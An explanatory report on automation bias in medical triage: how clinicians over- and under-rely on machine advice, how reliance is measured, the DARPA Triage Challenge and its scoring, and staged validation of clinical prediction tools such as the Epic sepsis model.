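A machine that shares a medic's priorities will still assess some casualties wrongly. Suppose a paramedic is about to give a pale, quiet man a red tag, but her program misses his internal bleeding and suggests yellow. If she switches to yellow, he waits behind people who need the ambulance less.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads to two kinds of mistake, both known from aviation. In an error of commission, people act on wrong advice, as this paramedic would. In an error of omission, they overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it, as when a monitor's alarm does not sound and nobody checks on the patient.

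People also reject good advice, which researchers call under-reliance. If the paramedic had chosen yellow and the program had correctly suggested red, keeping her own tag would have left the man waiting just as long. A remedy for automation bias can easily make under-reliance worse, because the simplest way to avoid following bad advice is to ignore all advice.

### How often clinicians follow bad advice

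In a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, radiologists were much less accurate when the machine's suggestion was wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so part of the drop comes from losing the machine's help.

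In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real machine's prediction. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, 25% being the level that a common DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong prediction.

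The 7% understates the problem because the 560 cases include all those where the machine was right and could not mislead anyone, but it may also overstate it because some experts would probably have changed their answers after two weeks anyway. The experts switched from wrong to right in only 29 cases. Judged by the 25% threshold, they lost nine more correct calls than they gained by siding with the machine against their first answer. Their estimates still moved closer to the truth on average, from about 14 percentage points away to 12.

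### Measuring reliance

To separate good reliance from bad, researchers record three things for each case: the person's first answer, the machine's advice, and the person's final answer. The 100 cases from the earlier example, in which the person alone is right in 80 and the machine in 85, then divide as follows:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 70 |
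| Wrong | Right | Right (correct switch) | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (good advice rejected) | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (correct hold) | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (bad advice followed) | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 |

Two fractions summarise the middle rows:

share of correct switches = correct switches ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

share of correct holds = correct holds ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

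The paramedic correctly switches in 9 of 15 cases (60%) and correctly holds in 4 of 10 (40%). Adding the 70 cases that both got right gives the team 83 correct answers. Schemmer and colleagues introduced these two measures in 2023 as "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance", and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas for both.

Neither share is very informative alone, because someone who always obeys the machine scores 100% on switches and 0% on holds, and someone who never looks at it scores the reverse. If s is the share for switches and h is the share for holds, the team's score is 70 + 15s + 10h. If the paramedic's holds stay at 40%, she needs at least 12 correct switches out of 15 to beat the machine's score of 85.

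*From Text to Trust* (2025) uses an older measure of over-reliance, the share of the machine's errors that end up as the person's final decision. In the 100 cases, that share is 11 out of 15, or 73%. But the paramedic had already made five of those 11 mistakes without any help, so the measure counts them as over-reliance even though the machine's influence did not cause them.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used the older kind of measure and ten used the newer. They also warn against substituting trust ratings, since people can trust a machine highly because it agrees with them. Only two of the experiments used people with relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated machine.

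Some advice can be followed in part. For a numerical estimate, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor puts a casualty's chance of survival at 40%, the program estimates 80%, and she settles on 60%, she has moved 20 of the 40 points towards the program's estimate, so the weight she gave it is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards another person's advice, and a study of cancer risk in which family doctors moved 54% of the way towards a machine's. Treatment decisions can combine the two sources in less simple ways. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians often adapted the machine's suggestion, which a count of acceptances and refusals alone would have missed. Those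 who saw a recommended treatment did better than if they had always followed it.

All the measures of correct reliance require a right answer. Where experts disagree, testers could count advice as wrong only if it falls outside the set of acceptable answers. A paramedic who switches from one acceptable answer to another would then have made neither kind of error. The measures also miss errors of omission unless testers treat the machine's silence as advice that nothing is wrong.

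### Joint Activity Testing

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, test people and machines together on cases where the machine does well, moderately and badly. They call this Joint Activity Testing. In their largest study, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in June 2025, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care patients on a screen. They saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes four conditions:

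- no help from the machine
- a percentage prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that marked the relevant data
- the prediction and the annotations together

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports a study in which good performance meant showing high concern for patients who turned out to be emergencies and low concern for the rest. Compared with working without the machine, participants did 53% to 67% better when its predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

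These percentages measure the change in nurses' concern against the gap that nurses showed, without the machine, between emergency patients and the others. They are not rates of wrong decisions. If unaided nurses rate emergency patients 7 on average and the others 3, the gap is 4 points. An improvement of 60% is then a shift of 2.4 points in the right direction. A loss of 100% is a shift of 4 points in the wrong direction, enough to give an emergency patient the same rating as someone in no danger. With a loss of 120%, nurses would rate the emergency patient as safer than someone in no danger.

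The loss is larger than the gain partly because people who already do well have more room on the scale to get worse than to improve. In this example, concern for an emergency patient can rise by only 3 points before it reaches 10, but it can fall by 7. The limits of the scale don't make the loss any less dangerous for the patient.

More worryingly, the losses came from cases that nurses found easy but the algorithm struggled with. The team could have done better than either nurses or the algorithm alone, but nurses consistently got these cases wrong when they saw a misleading prediction. Morey, Rayo and Woods think the participants were trying hard but did not reliably recognise bad predictions. If so, telling people to stay alert is unlikely to help much.

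The study is limited because most participants were undergraduates, and they looked at charts instead of patients. It also used only ten cases, so the worst results depend on just a few where the machine was badly wrong.

Testers need to report results separately for good, mediocre and bad advice, because an average can hide the harm that bad advice does. Suppose a machine is strongly right for 90 patients out of 100, improving nurses' performance by 60% each time, and strongly misleading for the other ten, worsening it by 108%. The average change is (0.9 × 60) − (0.1 × 108), a gain of about 43%. A service that saw only this average would not know that its nurses could no longer recognise an emergency in one patient out of ten. In triage, the bad advice tested should include tags that are too high and too low, and some casualties about whom the program gives no warning at all.

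Testing how people respond to a machine's errors is hard because a good program is seldom wrong. If it errs on 2% of casualties, a paramedic who tags 50 in a drill will encounter one error on average. Testers therefore have to add errors, and participants who notice them may become warier than they would be at work. The mammogram study dealt with this wariness by starting with ten correct suggestions.

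AI Frontiers argues that finding and patching failures isn't enough either, because no set of tests covers everything and a patch can create new faults. The researchers would prefer to use tests to help professionals notice and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

### Explanations

In the nursing study, explanations did very little to stop participants from following wrong predictions, although they gave participants something to check. The annotations sometimes pointed to data that did not support the prediction, but participants followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. Rayo told Ohio State University that the bar "swept everything else away".

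Other experiments have found much the same with other kinds of explanation:

- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be chance.
- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the machine more, largely in cases where it was wrong. Their accuracy did not improve.
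- *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples increased correct switches but reduced correct holds.
- In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) cites, a biased machine made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not undo the damage.

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that teams gained more over people alone when the machine gave explanations, but both can be true. If explanations made the paramedic in the 100-case example readier to follow the machine whether it was right or wrong, her correct switches might rise from 9 to 12 out of 15 and her correct holds might fall from 4 to 2 out of 10. Augmentation would increase, because the team would get 84 cases right instead of 83, but she would catch half as many of the machine's mistakes.

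That trade improves decisions on average if the machine is usually right, but it could still be a bad one if the errors she no longer catches are deadly. The meta-analysis found only a correlation, and experiments testing it would need to report switches and holds separately.

### Confidence that tracks correctness

A machine can also help by showing when it is unsure. *Beyond Accuracy* makes a mathematical argument for this and reports an experiment. Li and Steyvers had 110 people watch coloured dots move across a screen for three seconds and say which of four colours was most common. Participants gave an answer, saw the machine's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own answer. Each participant worked with one of five machines.

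The second column below gives the chance that a machine's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. At 50%, the confidence is no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Machine's accuracy | Confidence higher when right | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
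| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

People using the first machine did barely better than the machine alone, while people using the fourth, which was equally accurate, beat theirs by 12 points. The fifth machine was right much less often, but people using it still reached 78%, tying with the fourth group. The fifth group's unaided score was slightly higher than the fourth's, so the tie does not prove that accuracy stopped mattering. But the fifth group did significantly better than the first three groups, which all had more accurate machines.

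People did not make full use of the confidence ratings. Someone who followed the fourth machine whenever it was confident, and otherwise kept their own answer, would have scored about 84%, assuming the cases where it was not confident were no harder than usual for that person.

Conditions were also unusually favorable. Participants saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn how far to trust the machine's confidence. Paramedics would have to learn this in drills. When a machine's confidence is 99% reliable in this sense, it nearly reveals which answers are wrong. Real systems vary widely in this ability, and Li and Steyvers note that measuring and improving it in language models is still an open research problem. Raees and Papangelis list an experiment in which showing a machine's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance. A service should therefore check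 how well a program's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones before displaying it.

### Asking for the person's answer first

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few methods that helped, along with getting a second opinion. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier studies, cognitive forcing could make people accept less advice whether or not the advice was right.

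If so, correct holds go up and correct switches go down. For example, if the paramedic made 7 correct holds instead of 4, but only 6 correct switches instead of 9, the team would still get 83 right. This trade-off gets worse as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good advice that the paramedic might reject.

Medical experiments have not shown a clear advantage to giving doctors the machine's advice before they reach their own diagnosis or after. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed better than usual both when the machine gave the first opinion and when it gave the second. Neither order was clearly better than the machine alone. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who used the machine while working through a case did about as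 well as those who saw its output afterwards, and sometimes better. Doctors in that study who were wrong at first corrected themselves in 35% to 47% of cases after seeing the advice.

The order of answer and advice also affects the experiments. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked people to answer before seeing the machine's advice, because researchers need a first answer to count how often people switch. If answering first makes people more independent, these studies underestimate automation bias in products that show their advice immediately.

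A simpler measure is to make it easy to disagree with the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked a machine's suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If a triage program needs one tap to accept a tag and four to change it, responders will probably leave more wrong tags uncorrected, especially when they have forty more people to see.

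### Advice against the clock

People under time pressure seem to stick with whichever answer came first, the machine's or their own. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, neither of which used experts. Rastogi and colleagues showed the machine's prediction at the start, and people with less time were worse at moving away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues asked for the person's answer first, and people with less time were less willing to change it. A hurried responder might therefore follow a bad suggestion that appears at once and ignore a good one that appears later.

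Rosbach and colleagues tested experts and gave them a ten-second countdown for half of the images, about the time that responders spend on each casualty with the newer British triage tool. The experts relied on the machine more with the countdown, with an average reliance of 0.54 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave up a correct answer because of the machine's advice equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 in each condition. In those cases, their estimates were off by 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach's team conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread in both, the difference could easily be chance.

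Mastrianni's experiment is the closest to triage. Thirty-five clinicians trained in trauma care listened to reports on 12 simulated injured children and decided whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and the clinicians then had 30 seconds to finish. In some cases a screen summarised the findings as they came in. In others it also gave recommendations at the end. The researchers had made a quarter of these recommendations wrong.

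Clinicians with both the summary and the recommendations had 1.8 times the odds of a correct decision, compared with clinicians who had no support. The summary alone made no significant difference. But very few clinicians changed their minds because of a recommendation:

| | Changed to match the advice | Kept their own answer | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right | 15 | 51 | 23% switched |
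| First answer right, advice wrong | 2 | 29 | 94% held |

These clinicians showed almost no automation bias but a great deal of under-reliance. In the cases with recommendations, their final answers were right 64% to 68% of the time, depending on when they chose them, while the recommendations were right 75% of the time. The clinicians would have done better by following every recommendation, although nobody had told them how accurate the machine was.

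The table leaves out clinicians who had not yet answered when the advice appeared. When the advice was wrong, six of these 12 chose the wrong answer. This fits the idea that answering first protects people against bad advice, but the undecided clinicians may also have had harder cases.

Clinicians answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared in about a third of the decisions that had one. Twelve participants said they ignored all the recommendations. One surgeon objected that many of these decisions rest on values instead of data, and asked whose recommendations the machine had learned from. That is a reasonable question wherever the rules are incomplete, and it can't be answered by reporting higher accuracy.

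Giving people more time might not stop them from following a machine's wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants deliberated longer when more depended on the answer, yet they tended to follow wrong advice more often. This was only a trend, in an artificial task, but it is a reason not to assume that people will check a machine more carefully because lives are at stake.

In triage, a suggestion that takes ten seconds to appear will often arrive after the responder has turned to the next casualty, while one that appears immediately may sway her decision before she has looked properly. One compromise would be to let her choose a tag first and have the program interrupt only when it disagrees and is highly confident. She would then spend no extra time on most casualties. This would work only if the program's confidence were a reliable guide to whether it was correct, and it would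 not help a casualty whose bleeding both she and the program had missed.

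## Testing teams in simulated disasters

Most of the experiments on advice present the cases to people on a screen. At a mass-casualty incident, responders first have to find the casualties, some of whom may be in a cellar or under a bus, and the others wait while a responder walks to one of them. To test whether a machine helps with that, researchers have to send people into a simulated scene.

Researchers can hardly ever test a team in a real disaster, because nobody can schedule a train crash or repeat the same crash with and without drones. Randomising is even harder. A government could draw lots to decide which ambulance services get a new system, but most of them would wait years for an incident to use it on, and the few incidents that occurred would differ in almost everything else. According to TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, Jeremy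 Pamplin, the physician and retired US Army colonel who manages the challenge, also objects that trauma patients can't consent in advance, since nobody knows when they will need care.

An exercise avoids these problems because its designers control the scene. They can send a second pair of medics into the same wreckage, and they know where each casualty is and what is supposed to be wrong with them. After the Californian train crash, Kahn and colleagues had to use hospital records to work out what was wrong with each casualty. In *DARPA Triage Challenge*, Pamplin (2026) describes actors who wear chest sensors that record their true heart and breathing rates, while the organisers track each actor's position live.

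### The final of the DARPA Triage Challenge

DARPA made the exercises harder each year. In 2024 each course had 9 to 18 casualties, who lay still and well apart in daylight. In 2025 courses had up to 30 casualties and included darkness and smoke. The final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training centre near College Station, Texas. DARPA planned for up to 50 casualties per course, some completely hidden.

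The teams brought drones and ground robots, which first went through four component tests. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* sets out how each one worked:

1. **Finding casualties.** The machines had 15 minutes. Early finds earned more points, and reporting a casualty where there was none lost points.
2. **Rapid triage.** The machines had five minutes to identify the severely injured. They received the casualties' positions beforehand, so that the test measured only the assessment.
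3. **Trauma assessment.** The machines reported the type and place of each injury, how alert the casualty was, and how urgently the casualty needed evacuation.
4. **Vital signs.** The machines measured heart and breathing rates from a distance.

Actors can't fake an abnormal pulse, so for the last test the organisers used athletes pedalling on exercise bikes and endurance athletes with resting heart rates of about 40 beats a minute, TecnoAndroid reports.

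The best four teams advanced to two semifinal runs of 25 minutes each, one in an outdoor market after a tornado and one at a military base after a night attack. The best two then competed in a final at a critical infrastructure site with civilian and military casualties. In all these runs the machines worked with two medics. Under Pamplin's plan, published in May, the machines started and the medics entered five minutes later, after looking at what the machines had found. Ground robots had to stay at least two metres from a casualty and drones at least six, so only the medics could treat anyone. For the baseline, two medics worked without machines.

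The winner was RoboScout, a University of Maryland team with custom-built drones and three robot dogs. The drones searched open ground, and the dogs went into buildings and looked under vehicles. A dog measured a casualty's pulse by pointing a camera at the forehead and cheeks and detecting the tiny change in skin colour at each heartbeat. The medics saw a map on a tablet, with a coloured pin for each casualty. The system supplied both information (where people were and how fast they were breathing) and advice (a ranking of casualties for evacuation, produced by a program called Morty).

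*When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in* (Tucker, 2026) describes how medics used the map at a rehearsal that summer, a staged pile-up of 13 vehicles with about two dozen casualties. The machines had a ten-minute head start. Before entering, the medic James Martin used the numbers on the pins to divide the work, sending his partner to casualty 22 and taking casualty 1 himself. He praised the technology afterwards and said that a manikin with a groin wound would not have survived without immediate care. He may well be right, but no second pair of medics worked without the map, so the rehearsal could not show how long they would have taken to reach that manikin.

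### How DARPA scored the teams

DARPA combined five measures into one score for the runs with medics. The last two columns show invented results for two teams, assuming each measure runs from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Weight | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely injured casualties whom medics treat before they die | 20% | 60 | 90 |
| Fast, accurate location by the machines | 25% | 90 | 60 |
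| Fast, accurate first triage by the machines | 25% | 80 | 70 |
| Accurate evacuation priorities after assessment and treatment | 15% | 70 | 80 |
| Right casualties chosen for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% | 50 | 60 |
| **Weighted score** | | **72.5** | **71.5** |

Team X scores higher than Team Y even though its medics treat only 60% of the severely injured in time, compared with 90% for Team Y. This is because half of the weight goes to what the machines do, and finding a casualty quickly counts for more than treating one. The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the weights, as with any weighted sum of values. Moving two percentage points of weight from locating casualties to treating them would put Team Y ahead, by 72.1 to 71.9.

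Teams also got a bonus of 15 points if their machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario. Treatment had a weight of 20%, so a team without the bonus would have needed to treat another 75% of the severely injured to make up the difference, or 15 more people in a scene with 20. An operator who had nearly used up the allowance for manual control might therefore have scored higher by leaving a robot dog stuck in a doorway than by steering it to the casualty inside.

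The score is better suited to choosing a machine than to measuring care. DARPA wanted better sensors and more autonomy, and a disaster may leave no one free to steer robots. The number of casualties treated also depends on the medics, so a score based mainly on treatment would partly have ranked the medics. But the result is easy to misread. Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) reports that DARPA rewarded RoboScout for saving the most lives, but a team could win under this formula without doing so. An ambulance service looking to buy such a system should ask for the five results separately and look at treatment first.

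### What RoboScout and its medics achieved

RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while the medics working alone found about half. Five minutes before the end of the last run, the team stopped giving care to review its priorities and found three cases of hidden internal bleeding. UA.News' *Команда из Мэриленда выиграла $1,5 млн в конкурсе DARPA* reports that these casualties had at first seemed stable. Operators controlled the machines by hand for nearly 40% of each run, just within the limit for the bonus.

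These figures probably come from a single source. Infobae and UA.News both credit the technology site Ars Technica, and TecnoAndroid's account closely matches theirs. DARPA's scoring rules don't mention a baseline of medics working alone. The university's announcement (Herschbach, 2026) gives no comparison either, although it quotes DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, as saying the event had "decisively proven" the superiority of human–machine teams. The secondary accounts disagree about the number of casualties in the tornado market. Infobae reports 54, while TecnoAndroid gives both 54 and 34, so "about half" could mean 27 people or 17.

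Either number would be a large gain. Casualties get no treatment if nobody finds them, however good the triage protocol is, and two medics on foot would be likely to miss someone in a collapsed cellar. Drones can cover open ground while the medics are busy, and robot dogs can enter a building before anyone knows whether it is safe.

Finding more casualties doesn't settle who should be treated first, though. Two medics working for 25 minutes have 50 minutes of labour between them, or about a minute and a half for each of 34 casualties, before allowing for walking. Suppose that 20 are severely injured, and that medics alone find ten of them and treat eight, while medics with machines find all 20 and treat 14. The medics with machines treat six more people, but they leave six known casualties untreated instead of two. The number of casualties found doesn't show whether those were the right six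 to leave.

The evacuation measures come closer to answering that question, but they assume that each casualty has one correct priority. Testers could instead score the medics against a set of acceptable sequences for evacuating casualties.

Testers could also measure the effects of information and advice separately. Some pairs of medics would get a map with plain pins, others the same map with vital signs, and others the full version with triage colours and an evacuation order. If the plain pins produced nearly all the benefit, a service could leave out the ranking, along with any values its makers had built into it. The comparison would also show whether medics follow a wrong colour. DARPA already tracks the medics by GPS, so testers could check how often they went first to the casualty the machine ranked first, and what happened when the ranking was wrong.

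A map can also cause errors of omission. Medics who believe the pins show everybody may not look behind a wall where there is no pin. RoboScout's runs can't show how serious this is, because its system and medics missed nobody. To find out, testers would have to remove a few pins on purpose.

### Few runs and different medics

RoboScout worked with medics in three scenarios, and none of the published accounts gives the number of runs by medics alone. The number of runs matters more than the number of casualties, because the casualties within a run are not independent tests. If five people are in one basement and the medics don't notice the stairs, they miss all five.

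Results can change a lot from one scene to the next. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* lists the 2025 scores on the plane crash and night ambush courses. Each score is the number of injuries and other signs that a system identified correctly, minus penalties for wrong reports.

| Team | Plane crash | Night ambush |
|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 | 192 |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 |
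| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 |

DART, which used only drones, came first overall but fourth in the night ambush. Judged on that course alone, Coordinated Robotics and UAS-DTU would have seemed to have the best systems. In the 2026 final, RoboScout beat DART, whose drones were very fast but assessed each casualty only once. DART might have won in a scene where all the casualties were in the open and none got worse.

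A rule of thumb shows how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance:

runs in each group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

Suppose that the percentage of casualties found or treated varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points. Detecting a rise from 50% to 100% in casualties found would take about 16 × (15 ÷ 50)², or 1.4, runs in each group, so two might be enough. In practice testers would want more, if only to find out how much the results vary. Detecting a rise of 10 points in casualties treated would take 16 × (15 ÷ 10)², or 36, runs in each group. At 25 minutes each, those 72 runs would take 30 hours, plus the time to reset the scene and the actors' make-up. The final could plausibly reveal the gain in finding casualties with very few runs, but it was far too small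 to measure a modest improvement in choosing between them.

The medics also differ in experience. Martin had 19 years of it and worked in a trauma unit. A pair with that background might do better without drones than a newly qualified pair would do with them. Testers could therefore compare each pair's own results with and without the machines. The pair shouldn't work the same scene twice, because the second time they would remember where everybody was. Testers could instead build two scenes of similar difficulty and draw lots to decide which one each pair works with the machines and which one they work first.

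The two groups also differed in staffing. One had two medics, and the other had two medics plus a group of robots and their operators. Manual control took up 40% of the time, or ten minutes of a 25-minute run. The extra people might have found many of the missing casualties without any robots. A third group, with two medics and as many searchers on foot as the robots had operators, would show how much of the gain came from the technology.

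The five-minute head start may also be more than drones would get in a real disaster. It doesn't delay treatment if a drone can reach the scene before the ambulance, and Tucker describes a future in which medics study the map on the way. If the drones arrive in the same ambulance, the medics have to choose between waiting for the map and starting without it, and a casualty with a cut artery may not survive a five-minute wait.

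### Whether to test the machine alone

The full comparison described earlier needs a third group, the machine alone. In Texas, this group would be pointless for testing treatment. The robots may not come within two metres of a casualty, so they would treat nobody. Any medics would do better than that, and the team would show synergy by default.

Testing the machines alone makes good sense for finding and ranking casualties, and it takes little effort. The component tests already do this for separate tasks, although on different courses from the runs with medics. DARPA has also had people do the machines' tasks. A photograph from a March workshop, *DARPA Triage Challenge* (Flacks, 2026), shows a first responder triaging an actor to provide a benchmark for the machines' assessments.

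The most useful comparison would use the same casualties at the same moment. Testers could save Morty's evacuation order just before the first vehicles leave and score it alongside the order the medics chose. If Morty's order would have sent eight of the ten people who should have gone first and the medics sent seven, the medics' changes made the choice slightly worse, even if the team did far better than medics without machines. This would still not test Morty on its own, because its ranking depends on what operators steered the robots to see and on anything the medics had reported.

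### Acted injuries

About 500 volunteers, chosen from nearly 8,000 applicants, played the casualties. Make-up artists gave them fake wounds, and the organisers warmed the fake blood so that on a thermal camera it would cool on the ground like real blood. Each actor carried a small box with an earpiece, which signalled when their condition was supposed to get worse.

An actor playing someone with a hidden bleed has healthy circulation, so she lacks the cold, grey skin and racing pulse that blood loss causes. The machines and medics could detect the three hidden bleeds only through signs that the designers had arranged, which may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Stopping to look again was probably a good decision, but the team knew that the run would end in five minutes, and it earned points for choosing the right people for the first vehicles. Responders at a real incident don't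 know when it will end, and someone could die because treatment was paused.

A model can also learn to recognise features of the exercise rather than signs of injury. RoboScout trained its models on more than 4,000 colour images and 1,000 thermal and 3D images of injured people, along with artificial images. According to TecnoAndroid, nothing worked on the first day of the final, and the team retrained its models overnight. The winning models had therefore been adjusted during the event, and a team in a real disaster would not have a night to do this. Josh Gaus, a RoboScout engineer, says in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that what a robot can recognise depends on what people have taught it to look for. A method that reads a pulse from the colour of a face also needs testing on dark skin, and on faces covered in dust or blood.

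DARPA's separate Data Competition uses the records of real trauma patients instead of acted injuries. Teams predict, from the first few minutes of data, who will need a life-saving treatment such as a blood transfusion. Pamplin's results for 2025, when the dataset held about 6,000 cases, use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of patients needing the treatment whom the program identified and the percentage of patients not needing it whom the program correctly ruled out. Guessing gives 50%.

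With vital signs alone, five of the nine teams scored above 70% on predicting who would need blood, and none scored above 80%. For five of the six kinds of treatment, including controlling bleeding and relieving pressure in the chest, no team scored above 80%. Adding hospital records helped, but a responder in a ruined market doesn't have them. The vital signs in the contest were also continuous recordings from medical equipment, which are probably better than what a robot dog can measure from two metres away.

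Pamplin says that developers must still check the finalists' models on real trauma patients. He expects the next step to be robots that physically help people. He warns that a robot could injure or kill a casualty if it moves them without an exact diagnosis.

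## Testing decision support with real patients

An actor who gets the wrong tag in an exercise goes home afterwards, but a patient may die of it. Developers therefore usually test decision support on real patients in stages, and let the program influence care a little more at each one:

1. **Past records.** The program makes predictions about patients whose outcomes are already known.
2. **Silent running.** The program works on live patients, but staff don't see its output.
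3. **Supervised pilot.** A few staff use the program while researchers watch closely.
4. **Controlled trial.** Researchers compare care with the program and care without it.

A program can pass one stage and fail the next, because each stage catches a different kind of error.

### Past records and the Epic sepsis model

Tests on past records catch bad predictions. The AUC measures whether sicker patients get higher scores, but a program can have a perfect AUC and still estimate every patient's risk at twice the true figure. A service that sent its best crew whenever the estimated risk was above 10% would then send it to patients whose real risk was 6%. Researchers therefore need to check calibration too. They also need to test the program on records from hospitals that did not supply the training data, which is called external validation.

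The best-known failure at this stage was a model meant to warn of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, which makes electronic records software for American hospitals, included the model in its product, and hundreds of hospitals had it before outsiders published a thorough check. Epic's own figures put the AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. Only 7% of the sepsis patients were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics from their doctors in time.

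Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. A later study at the same hospital, by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), helps explain the original model's problems. When they counted predictions from the whole stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection, so much of the model's apparent skill came from the doctors. A triage program tested on ambulance records could have the same flaw if the records include treatments that crews gave after setting the priority.

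Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of triage technology. Across four studies of adults in emergency departments, the pooled AUC for predicting critical illness was 0.874, which is high, but many of the prediction studies were weak on calibration and external validation. The review also projects 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. These projections are based on assumed thresholds and rates of illness, and nobody has observed them in a hospital.

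### Silent running and supervised pilots

Silent running, in which the program processes live patient data but clinicians don't see its output, reveals problems that are missing from tidy old records, such as blood pressure readings that reach the program ten minutes late, or a winter with a new virus. It also lets researchers compare how clinicians and the program each perform alone on the same patients, without putting anyone at risk.

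A study at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York came close to this design. During two months of 2024, triage nurses predicted whether each patient would need admission, and researchers compared their predictions with a model's. According to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), the study covered 46,912 visits. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. The nurses identified 64.8% of admitted patients and the model 70.8%. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that combining the two did not make the predictions significantly more accurate. Admission is an awkward reference standard, though, because hospital doctors decide it. A model could score well by learning whom the hospital tends to admit, whether or not those patients need admission.

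Who judges the answers also matters. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* describes a study in Riyadh in which a research assistant entered patients' details into ChatGPT after an emergency physician had triaged them as usual. A consultant who didn't know either answer then judged the cases where the two differed. This settles disagreements with little effort, but nobody reviewed a case if the physician and the program gave the patient the same rating and it was too low.

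Silent running can't show what staff will do with the advice, which is the purpose of a pilot. DECIDE-AI, a reporting standard that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers this early stage. It asks researchers to describe:

- the intended users and patients, and how the users were trained
- the version of the program, and any changes made during the study
- how often users followed the advice, and where they departed from it
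- errors, harms and problems with using the program

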